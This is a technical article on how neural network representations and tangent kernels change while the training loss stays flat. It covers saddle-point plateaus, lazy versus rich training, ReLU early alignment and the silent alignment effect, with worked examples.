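# Representation Change During Flat Training Loss in Neural Networks

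## What the training loss measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to known answers, and the training loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs still are. The loss often falls smoothly, but sometimes it barely changes for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops. Statistical physicists began to explain plateaus in the 1990s. More recently, theorists have proved that a simple network's internal workings can reorganise around its task while the loss stays nearly constant, and experimenters have measured the same effect in larger networks.

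Why this is possible becomes clear once the loss is on paper. Take P training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and write f(x) for the network's output. The squared-error loss is

L = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

In most networks, hidden units turn the input into a list of activations, and an output layer combines them into a prediction. The activations are the network's representation of the input, or its features, and the loss depends on them only through the prediction. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, similarly distinguishes the loss, which measures the error of the current predictor, from representation learning, which concerns the input directions on which that predictor depends, and says that the two need not change together.

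A two-layer linear network can change its representation without changing its loss. Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x and its representation is h(x) = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can completely change the hidden activations, but the two Qs cancel in the output, so every prediction and the loss stay the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of lowest-loss solutions for such networks and found that it allows nearly arbitrary representations. For a task about placing items in a hierarchy, they chose a lowest-loss solution whose hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, however, the data determine the pattern of similarities between the items' representations.

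Some of this freedom is harmless. If Q is a rotation, it preserves all distances and angles between representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that centred kernel alignment, a common score for comparing two representations, is unchanged by rotations and uniform rescalings but changes under other stretching.

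### The prediction equation

To tell whether a representation has turned toward the task, we have to know what the task depends on. Theorists therefore generate the labels with a known function, the teacher, and the network, called the student, is trained only on the labelled examples. If the teacher is y = β·x, the labels depend only on the input direction β. Theorists also tend to replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps, in which the parameters θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L.

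Under gradient flow the chain rule gives the motion of any prediction: df(x, t)/dt = ∇f(x, t) · dθ/dt, with gradients taken over the parameters. The gradient of the squared-error loss is −Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, t)) ∇f(xᵢ, t). Substituting one into the other yields

df(x, t)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ, t) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, t)), where K(x, x′, t) = ∇f(x, t) · ∇f(x′, t)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It sets how strongly an error on the training input xᵢ pushes the prediction at x. (Many papers put a learning rate or a factor 1/P in front, which only changes the unit of time.)

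On the training set, K is a P by P matrix. Collect the remaining errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ) in a vector r. The prediction equation then becomes dr/dt = −Kr, and the loss obeys

dL/dt = −rᵀKr

While K stays constant, the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). The eigenvectors and the relative sizes of their eigenvalues determine which patterns of error disappear first. The overall scale of K determines how long learning takes, so dividing K by a thousand makes the same learning take a thousand times as long. Even if the labels lie along the top eigenvector, the loss will hardly move when the kernel is small. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) describes the silent alignment effect, which depends on this distinction between the kernel's eigenvectors and its overall scale.

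For the two-layer linear network with a single output, the kernel has a simple form:

K(x, x′) = (W₁x)·(W₁x′) + ‖W₂‖² x·x′

The first term is the inner product of the two hidden representations, so it changes when they do, unless both are only rotated in the same way. The second term reflects the geometry of the raw inputs and carries no information about the task. It can still make some errors shrink faster than others if the inputs vary more in some directions. Whitening prevents this by transforming the inputs so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which for zero-mean inputs means (1/P) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ = I. If the kernel favours the teacher's direction when the data are whitened, this is due to training, apart from chance effects of the random initialization.

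When all weights are zero, both terms in the formula vanish, so K = 0 and training does not change the weights, however large the error. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. For a single input x = 1 with label 1 and one hidden unit, the loss is ½(1 − w₂w₁)², which equals 0.5 at the origin. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.490, and setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports the common belief that saddle points, rather than bad local minima, are the main obstacle to training in high-dimensional problems.

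### Lazy and rich training

If the kernel K never changes, adding up the prediction equation over time gives f(x, t) = f(x, 0) + Σᵢ cᵢ(t) K(x, xᵢ). The functions K(x, xᵢ) are fixed before training begins, and the labels influence only the coefficients cᵢ. A fixed kernel therefore rules out feature learning, because the network can only reweight the features it started with.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this regime lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Throughout training, a lazy model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, and its kernel stays nearly fixed. Jacot and colleagues had proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a particular scaling of the weights. As the layers widen, each hidden activation changes less, but the small changes together are enough to fit the data. In the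 opposite regime, rich training, the features and the kernel change substantially.

Width alone does not determine whether a network trains lazily, with its weights barely moving. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the labels. Large initial weights have the same effect in many networks, provided the initial output stays bounded. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer student networks on the outputs of a teacher network with three neurons. Students with small and large initial weights both reached nearly zero training loss, so the final loss did not distinguish them, but the students' neurons aligned with the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small. In a 100-dimensional version, performance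 on new data worsened as the initial weights grew.

Lazy training also restricts the shape of the loss curve. Under gradient flow on squared error with a fixed kernel, the speed at which the loss falls is a sum of decaying exponentials, so the loss falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly after that. If the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops steeply, the kernel must have changed, though possibly only in scale.

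Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, tested whether growth in the kernel's size alone explains how fast a network learns. They trained a network with layers of 500 units to separate odd from even handwritten digits and compared its loss with that of two simulations, one using the initial kernel and the other using the same kernel scaled up to the final kernel's size. The real network learned faster than both, so growth alone did not account for its speed. Although the experiment covers only one task and one small network, it shows that the kernel's shape needs to be measured separately from its size.

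### Measuring features without the loss

The standard score for the kernel's shape is kernel alignment:

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

Here y is the vector of training labels and ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm of K, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ.

Two training examples are enough to illustrate A. Their labels are y = (1, −1), and the kernel K starts as the identity matrix. Then yᵀKy = 2, ‖K‖ = √2 and ‖y‖² = 2, so A = 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.707. Adding yyᵀ, a rank-one spike along the labels, raises the numerator to 6 and ‖K‖ to √10, so A = 6/(2√10) ≈ 0.949. The choice of spike follows a toy model by Shan and Bordelon, in which the features evolve so as to speed up learning and the final kernel is the initial one plus a multiple of yyᵀ. The table adds a third case, the spiked kernel divided by a thousand. The last column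 assumes that the network's output starts at zero and that the kernel then stays fixed.

| Kernel | Matrix rows | Alignment | Eigenvalue along y | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.707 | 1 | 0.69 |
| With spike | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 0.949 | 3 | 0.23 |
| With spike, divided by 1,000 | (0.002, −0.001), (−0.001, 0.002) | 0.949 | 0.003 | 231 |

The small spiked kernel is better aligned than the identity and more than 300 times slower.

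The starting value of 0.707 is high because there are only two examples. An identity kernel, which has no trace of the task in it, has an alignment of 1/√P on P examples, or about 0.03 for a thousand, so a raw value means little without its baseline. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argued that there is a more serious problem, which is that alignment can track performance badly unless the mean is first subtracted from the features. Across a set of kernels on one classification dataset, the centred score had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy and the uncentred score −0.45. Atanasov and colleagues and Shan and Bordelon all cite this paper for their measure but use the uncentred formula. Kernel alignment can detect a kernel turning toward the training labels whatever the kernel's scale, but it doesn't detect growth or distinguish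 a real pattern from memorised labels.

The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, looks at input directions instead. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input x:

G = average over x of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), G, are the input directions on which the prediction depends most. For a linear predictor f(x) = w·x, G is wwᵀ, and the only relevant direction is w. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) linked this matrix to the features that trained networks learn and noted that it can be computed for any predictor. When the teacher depends on r directions, researchers can compare the top r eigenvectors of G with the subspace those directions span. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, reports the squared cosine of the largest principal angle between the two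 subspaces, which is close to 1 only if the student has recovered every direction. Multiplying the output by a nonzero constant rescales G but doesn't change its eigenvectors, so the AGOP can reveal the right directions even when the student's output is still tiny. It cannot show what function the student computes along those directions, because different functions, such as x₁ and x₁³, can have the same leading eigenvector.

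A readout refit asks what the features would be good for. One freezes them at some moment of training, fits a new output layer v and records the error:

R = minimum over v with ‖v‖ ≤ B of (1/P) Σᵢ (yᵢ − v·h(xᵢ))²

The new layer is used only for measurement and never enters the training run. The limit B matters because a hidden layer with as many units as examples can usually fit any labels, even from random features. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar normalises each feature and keeps the same limits on the coefficients at every checkpoint, so that a lower error reflects better features rather than looser limits. A refit can show that the features already support a better predictor than the current one, but it can't show whether training will ever find that predictor.

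### Four ways for a loss to look flat

Under gradient flow, the loss is flat when rᵀKr is close to zero, which can happen at different points in training. Before the first drop, the error r is at its largest and the kernel K is small. This is usual for a network with small initial weights, which starts near the saddle point at zero.

Between drops in the loss, the network has fitted part of the target, and the remaining error lies along eigenvectors of K whose eigenvalues are still small. Targets with several separate components often produce this staircase-shaped loss curve.

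After the network has fitted the data, r is close to zero and the loss stays flat however the kernel changes. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk through the set of lowest-loss solutions, which keeps changing the hidden representations without changing the outputs. Gradient flow on squared error would not cause this motion, because its gradient vanishes with r, so something else has to drive it, such as noise, a penalty on large weights or a small leftover error. Grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted the training data, happens in this stage.

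The remaining case falls outside gradient flow, which cannot raise the loss because rᵀKr is never negative. Real optimisers take steps of finite size and can overshoot. The optimiser Muon, in its exact form, sets all nonzero singular values of a gradient matrix to one, so its steps do not shrink near a minimum. Under such a rule, a single weight can alternate forever between two points on either side of the minimum, and the mean of two successive losses then stays constant while the weight keeps moving. A network with many weights can keep improving along other directions during this oscillation. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* Kumar reports oscillations of this kind that lasted thousands of steps. In some runs, the features kept aligning to the teacher while the averaged loss stayed flat or even rose.

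In all four cases, "flat" means flat within some band and on some scale, and a claim about a plateau is incomplete without both. Kumar, in *Awakening of the Buddha*, marks where the loss leaves bands of 1% and 5%. Even within the 1% band, the network's output can change greatly. If the label is 1 and the output grows a thousandfold, from 0.000001 to 0.001, the loss only falls from 0.500 to 0.499. Late in training, a loss that falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 looks flat on a linear axis, although it has fallen by 99%. The scale of the time axis also affects whether a curve appears to have plateaus. A fixed kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001 gives a loss curve that falls ever more slowly on a linear time axis. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the same curve shows two plateaus, each followed by a drop, even though the features never change.

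## Early theory: plateaus as slow escape from saddle points

Saad and Solla (1995) explained one kind of plateau by tracking a few overlaps between weight vectors. Their paper, *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analyses a student network with K hidden units that learns from a teacher network with M hidden units. Each training step uses a fresh random example, so the average loss at any moment is also the student's error on new data.

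Both networks are soft committee machines, which means that the output is the plain sum of the hidden units:

f(x) = Σᵢ g(Jᵢ·x), where g(z) = erf(z/√2)

The function g rises in an S shape from −1 to 1. Training changes only the weight vectors Jᵢ. The teacher has the same form, but its vectors Bₙ are fixed. The inputs have N independent components, each with mean zero and variance one.

When N is large, the quantities Jᵢ·x and Bₙ·x have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their covariances determine it completely. These covariances are simply the overlaps between the weight vectors:

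Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ and Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ

The error therefore depends on the student's weights only through Q, the student-student overlaps, and R, the student-teacher overlaps. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters. Three student units and three teacher units give 15 of them, whether the inputs have a thousand components or a million. Each student-teacher overlap follows

dRᵢₙ/dα = η ⟨(y − f(x)) g′(Jᵢ·x) (Bₙ·x)⟩

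Here η is the learning rate, α is the number of examples seen divided by N, and the brackets denote averages over inputs. The student-student overlaps obey a similar equation with an extra term in η². A companion paper by Saad and Solla, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, gives the averages in closed form, so one can calculate the whole training run without simulating a network.

### The symmetric plateau

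Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units, three teacher units and η = 0.1, with teacher vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The error fell quickly at first and then stayed flat for a long time. On this plateau every student unit resembled every teacher unit equally. For small η, the equations have a fixed point there:

Qᵢₖ = 1/(2K − 1) for all i and k, and Rᵢₙ = 1/√(K(2K − 1)) for all i and n

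With K = 3, the overlaps are 0.2 and about 0.258, and the error is 0.0203. Each student vector is about 0.258 times the sum B₁ + B₂ + B₃, so the student's weights already lie in the teacher's three-dimensional subspace, but they all point in the same direction. Because the output still depends on only that one input direction, the student's AGOP would have one nonzero eigenvalue, while the teacher's has three.

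The fixed point is a saddle point. It attracts the overlaps along most directions and repels them along the one that makes the units differ. Suppose that each student unit leans slightly toward one teacher unit, so that this overlap rises by r while its overlaps with the other teacher units each fall by r/(K − 1). Saad and Solla showed that such a change leaves the student-student overlaps and the error unchanged to first order. The asymmetry then grows exponentially:

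r(α) = r₀ e^(λα), where λ = η/τ and τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For K = 3, τ is about 21.7, so at η = 0.1 the asymmetry grows by a factor of e each time α increases by 217. The plateau ends when r reaches some size r₁ at which the units differ enough to affect the error. Setting r(α) = r₁ and solving for α gives the plateau's length:

α_exit = (τ/η) ln(r₁/r₀)

The formula contains a logarithm because the asymmetry grows exponentially. It takes as long to grow from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ as from 0.01 to 0.1, so each tenfold reduction in the initial asymmetry lengthens the plateau by the same amount, here about 500 units of α. With r₀ = 10⁻¹² and r₁ = 0.1, the formula gives a plateau of about 5,500 units.

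The plateau is so long partly because of the choice of starting point. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps between different vectors from the range 0 to 10⁻¹². Random vectors in N dimensions typically have overlaps of order 1/√N, so overlaps this small would arise by chance only with around 10²⁴ input components. For N = 10,000, the initial asymmetry would be about 0.01, and the same formula gives a plateau of about 500.

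The error barely changes during most of the asymmetry's growth. Expanding the error one order further for K = 3 and small η shows that it falls by about 0.10r². It therefore stays within 1% of its plateau value until r reaches about 0.044. If the asymmetry started at 10⁻¹², it has by then grown by more than ten orders of magnitude.

A larger learning rate shortens the plateau in proportion, as Saad and Solla confirmed by solving the full equations for several values of η. But above a certain rate, the perfect solution becomes unstable. According to *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), when the student has more units than the teacher, the plateau's height stays the same and its length grows in proportion to K.

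In the standard case, all the student units specialize at once because the teacher's units are equally important. Saad and Solla found that if some teacher units matter more than others, the student escapes in several steps, starting with the most important unit. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, which limits the method to narrow networks. However, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) adapts it to networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension.

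### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

Plateaus can occur without a nonlinear activation function. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found that deep linear networks show long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss, much like nonlinear networks. A deep linear network can only compute a linear function of its input, but *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding even one hidden layer makes the learning problem non-convex and changes how training proceeds.

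For a two-layer network, take whitened inputs and collect the correlations between inputs and labels in a matrix. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. If the weights are lined up with these modes, the modes don't interact. Each one depends on two numbers, its strength a in the first layer and its strength b in the second, and the network has learned it when the product u = ab equals s. Gradient flow gives

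da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

When a and b are small, the network is near the saddle point at zero and both change slowly. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

du/dt = 2u(s − u), with the solution u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

This is a sigmoid curve. At first u grows as e^(2st), and it reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). This time again depends on the logarithm of the starting size, and the network learns stronger modes first. A network with no hidden layer has a fixed kernel, so its loss has no initial plateau.

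Two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at u₀ = 10⁻⁶, are enough to produce a staircase-shaped loss curve. The loss in the table is ½(3 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)².

| Time | Strong mode u₁ | Weak mode u₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.00002 | 4.976 |
| 3.5 | 2.993 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 7 | 3.000 | 0.546 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

By time 1.5 the loss has fallen by only half a percent. The two modes started out equal, but the strong one is now about 400 times larger, so the network's tiny output already points almost entirely along the strong mode. Between the two drops the network sits near another saddle point, where it has learned the strong mode and the weak one is still close to zero. The weak mode keeps growing during this time, but it has little effect on the loss while it is small.

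This account depends partly on the assumption that the weights line up with the modes. Random initial weights don't satisfy this assumption exactly, and the next section describes how small weights become aligned during the plateau. Even so, the account has been useful outside machine learning. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce several patterns in how children acquire concepts, including progressive differentiation, in which broad categories separate before finer ones.

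### ReLU neurons turn before they grow

Most modern networks use nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units from small initial weights. The weight vectors turned toward a small number of directions while the loss stayed roughly constant, before the loss fell.

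The reason becomes visible once we separate each weight vector's direction from its length. Write the network as f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). Under gradient flow on squared error, a single neuron with input weights w and output weight a follows

dw/dt = a D and da/dt = w·D, where D = Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢ over the inputs with w·xᵢ > 0

Only inputs that activate the neuron contribute to D. If all the weights have a small size λ, the network's output is of order λ², so the errors are nearly equal to the labels. D then depends only on the data and on which inputs activate the neuron.

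The difference a² − ‖w‖² never changes under these equations. Assume that it starts at zero, so that a = ±‖w‖, and let s be the sign of a. Writing w as its length times a unit vector u gives

d ln‖w‖/dt = s (u·D) and du/dt = s (D − (u·D) u)

Neither right-hand side contains the length of w, so a neuron turns just as fast when its weights are a millionth as when they are a tenth. The logarithm of the length also changes at a speed that doesn't depend on λ, but a weight of size λ must grow by a factor of 1/λ before it noticeably affects the output. This growth takes time proportional to ln(1/λ), while the time needed to turn doesn't depend on λ.

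Suppose D has length one and stays fixed, a is positive, and the neuron starts at right angles to D with ‖w‖ = 10⁻⁶. By time 5, the angle between w and D has shrunk from 90° to less than 1°. The length of w has grown 74-fold but is still 0.00007, and the neuron's contribution to the output is on the order of that length squared. The length doesn't reach one until about time 14.5.

In a real dataset, D changes whenever the neuron turns far enough to activate a different set of inputs. Neurons with positive output weights turn to increase u·D, and those with negative output weights turn to decrease it. They come to rest at the maxima and minima of this function on the unit sphere. Maennel and colleagues called these points extremal vectors. With P training examples, there are at most 3^P activation patterns and at most one extremal vector for each, regardless of how many neurons the network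 has. Usually there are far fewer extremal vectors. A neuron that no training input activates has D = 0 and never moves.

After the neurons have turned, they grow at a rate set by the length of D, so groups of neurons become large enough to affect the network's output one after another. Maennel and colleagues concluded that, for vanishing initial weights, training can produce only finitely many functions on a given dataset, and that a wider network cannot produce any others. They described the last steps of their proof as informal, at the level of a "physicist's proof".

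Their experiments fit the theory in simple cases. A network with 200 hidden units, trained on five points with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, usually learned a function that connected the points with straight lines. The same network with larger initial weights learned a much more arbitrary curve. They also compared ordinary training on handwritten digits with an idealized procedure that adds one neuron at a time. The two reached similar accuracy with many training examples but clearly different accuracy with few, so the idealization misses something about ordinary training.

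### Alignment that leads to a dead end

The hidden changes described so far prepare the network for a later drop in the loss, but hidden changes can also prevent one. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, made the ReLU analysis rigorous for small but finite initial weights. They proved that after a time proportional to ln(1/λ), nearly all neurons either point along extremal vectors or have stopped responding to the training data, while the network's output is still close to zero. The initial scale λ must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the network's width. The theorem also assumes that the function u·D has no saddle points on the sphere, which is true for all two-dimensional inputs but can fail for more complex data.

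They then applied the result to three data points. One example that meets their conditions has inputs at −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, and a constant second input that acts as a bias. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly:

f(x) = max(0, 0.05 − x) + max(0, 0.05 + x)

This dataset has only one extremal vector. It is horizontal, so a neuron pointing along it responds equally to all three inputs. During the early plateau, every neuron that has a positive output weight and can still learn turns toward this vector. When these neurons grow, they act as a single neuron that is active on all three points. The best fit such a neuron can achieve is the ordinary least-squares line, which here is the constant 0.7. The mean squared-error loss, with its factor of ½, falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there permanently.

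The remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a positive output weight that responded only to the rightmost point would lower the loss, but no such neuron is left after the early alignment. The neurons with negative output weights cannot lower the loss by pulling down the middle of the line, because any ReLU neuron active at the middle point is also active on at least one side, where it does at least as much harm as it does good in the middle. These neurons stay small and contribute nothing.

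Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds at any width, including the limit of infinitely many neurons. It doesn't contradict earlier proofs that very wide networks reach the lowest possible loss, since those proofs require either a smooth activation function or infinitely many data points. They rely on the network always having some neurons in every direction, which early alignment can prevent.

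This failure depends on the initial weights and the activation function, though. Boursier and Flammarion assume that each neuron's output weight starts at least as large as its input weights, which keeps the output weights from changing sign. Without that condition, the network does fit these three points. It can also fit them if inactive units pass on a small signal (a "leaky" ReLU), unless the initial weights shrink as the network gets wider. In another experiment without the condition on the weights, the network still got stuck, behaving like five neurons on data that needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion think such solutions may still predict new data well because they are simple. But during the plateau, the features became more ordered while the network became less able to fit the training data. Observing that neurons converge on a few directions is therefore not enough to determine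 whether those directions are sufficient for the task.

### Search and growth in turns

In all these models, several quantities are too small to affect the loss during a plateau, and the first to grow large enough causes the next drop. Kunin and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern as alternating gradient flows. Kumar credits them with proving that, for diagonal linear networks in the limit where the initial weights go to zero, training alternates between finding a direction and growing a feature along it.

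A diagonal linear network has one pair of weights for each input coordinate, so f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢxᵢ. Let cᵢ be the correlation between coordinate i and the current error. While the loss is flat, the error hardly changes, so each cᵢ is nearly constant and the product aᵢbᵢ grows in size roughly as e^(2|cᵢ|t). Eventually one product becomes large enough to lower the loss noticeably, which changes the error and therefore the growth rate of every other coordinate.

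Some of the growth on a plateau may prove unnecessary. If the labels depend only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, the second coordinate also grows, at 0.8 times the rate of the first. Once the first coordinate accounts for the labels, nothing drives the second to keep growing.

Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops. In the two-mode example above, the strong mode takes about 0.73 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting size. Reducing that starting size a thousandfold delays the drop by about 1.15 units but barely changes its shape. As the initial weights approach zero, plateaus therefore take up nearly all of the time needed to fit the data.

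## The silent alignment effect, 2021

Around 2020, researchers began to measure the neural tangent kernels of ordinary image classifiers during training and found that the kernels become more aligned with the labels. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the kernel's largest and average eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold. The growth was uneven, and the 40 largest of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of their sum. Centred kernel alignment with the labels also rose. In another experiment, they mixed 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits with 1,000 digits that had random labels, and alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits.

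A kernel can change a lot without becoming more useful, so Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested how useful the kernel was at different points in training. They trained a 20-layer network normally up to some epoch (one pass through the training data), froze the kernel there and finished training with the frozen kernel. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the initial kernel's error, but a frozen kernel didn't match ordinary training until 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs had passed. After changing rapidly at first, the kernel kept changing at a slow, steady pace for the rest of training, even when the learning rate was constant.

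Shan and Bordelon offered a reason for the turning in two-layer ReLU networks. For randomly labelled data, they calculated that early in training the part of the kernel formed by the hidden activations grows about P/2 times as fast along the labels as in an average direction, where P is the number of examples. Their calculation assumes that no unit switches on or off for any training example and that the output already points somewhat toward the labels. They also trained a convolutional network on 100 CIFAR-10 images, dividing its output by different constants to make training richer. The losses began to fall in much the same way, but fell faster in the richer networks once their kernels had started to align.

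In most of these experiments, the kernel turned and grew while the loss was falling, which makes it hard to tell what came first. Atanasov and colleagues found conditions under which the kernel turns first, while it is still tiny and the loss has hardly moved, and from then on grows without turning. They called this silent alignment.

### How the kernel turns

Their main calculation concerns a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx with N hidden units, trained on whitened data. The labels are y = β·x. Write s for the length of β, which is the strength of the signal, and b = β/s for its direction. All weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. Averaged over whitened examples, the squared-error loss is

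L = ½ ‖β − Wᵀa‖²

and gradient flow gives

dW/dt = a (β − Wᵀa)ᵀ and da/dt = W (β − Wᵀa)

At first the network's effective weight vector Wᵀa is negligible next to β, so both equations become linear: dW/dt = aβᵀ and da/dt = Wβ. Let p = Wb be the hidden activations for an input that points along the task direction. Then dp/dt = sa and da/dt = sp, with the solution

a(t) = a₀ cosh(st) + p₀ sinh(st) and p(t) = p₀ cosh(st) + a₀ sinh(st)

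As t increases, cosh(st) and sinh(st) both approach ½e^(st), so a and p become nearly equal and grow together. The hidden activations don't change for inputs at right angles to β.

The kernel follows from the formula K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖a‖² x·x′. If the network has many more hidden units than inputs, the random vectors a₀ and p₀ are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length close to q = Nσ². This gives

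K(x, x′) ≈ 2q cosh²(st) · xᵀ[I + tanh²(st) bbᵀ]x′

The factor in front of the bracket is the kernel's scale, and the bracket is its shape. At t = 0 the bracket is the identity, which contains no information about the task. A rank-one spike along b then appears with strength tanh²(st), which reaches 0.58 at st = 1, 0.93 at st = 2 and 0.99 at st = 3. Since σ appears only in the scale, the kernel aligns with b in a time of order 1/s, however small the initial weights are.

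The output is still small at this point. Its component along β is about q sinh(2st), so by st = 3 the loss has fallen by a fraction of about 403q/s. To keep the fall within 1%, q must be below about s/40,000. With 100 hidden units and s = 1, σ must therefore be below about 0.0005. Many common initializations give output weights whose squares sum to order one, which is far too large.

### Why the kernel then only grows

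The matrix aaᵀ − WWᵀ doesn't change under gradient flow, because training changes aaᵀ and WWᵀ by the same amount. Its diagonal entries are the differences a² − ‖w‖², which also stay constant for each neuron in a ReLU network. Since the matrix starts with a size of order q, aaᵀ and WWᵀ must be almost equal once the weights are much larger than they were at the start. W must then be close to a rank-one matrix arᵀ for some unit vector r, and the early phase has already aligned r with b.

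Every hidden unit now responds to the same input direction and differs from the others only in strength. Substituting W = abᵀ into the kernel formula and writing u for ‖a‖² gives

K(x, x′) = u(t) · xᵀ[I + bbᵀ]x′

The size u follows the same sigmoid curve as a single mode in a deep linear network, and the bracket no longer changes. During the early phase u grows as ½q e^(2st), so it reaches half its final value at about

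t_half = (1/2s) ln(2s/q)

Alignment takes about 3/s. As with ReLU neurons, making the initial weights ten times smaller doesn't change the alignment time but lengthens the plateau, here by about 2.3/s.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same two timescales when the dimensions are large and the network has many directions to learn. At any fixed time after the start, the relevant singular spaces of the network have begun to align with those of the task, while the singular values are still at their initial scale. The singular values move away from zero only at a time of about log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the initial weights. The network then learns the task's directions from strongest to weakest, as a threshold moves across their singular values.

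The calculation also assumes that both layers learn at the same rate. In their conference talk *When are Neural Networks Kernel Learners?*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan noted that early kernel learning depends on the relative learning rates of the layers. In the extreme case where W has a learning rate of zero, the equations above show that p never changes and the features cannot turn.

### A case small enough to solve exactly

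In one example, a network has one hidden unit and two whitened inputs. The loss is L = ½‖β − aw‖² with β = (1, 0). Training starts from a = 0.01 and w = (0, 0.01), so the unit doesn't respond to the relevant input at first.

Here one can solve the full equations without the small-weight approximation. The conserved quantity a² − ‖w‖² is zero, so a and ‖w‖ stay equal. The term aw points along w and cannot turn it, which leaves only the pull of β. The angle θ between w and β therefore follows dθ/dt = −sin θ. Solving this equation and the one for the size of the weights gives

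cos θ = tanh t and a² = cosh² t / (10,000 + t + ½ sinh 2t)

| Time | Squared cosine of w and β | Length of w | Kernel alignment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.929 | 0.038 | 0.863 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.890 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.263 | 0.894 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.596 | 0.894 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.019 |

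By t = 3, the squared cosine is 0.99 and the loss has fallen by 2%. The loss halves at about t = 4.86. If both weights start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the squared cosines in the table do not change, but the loss has fallen by only two parts in a million at t = 3 and doesn't halve until about t = 9.46.

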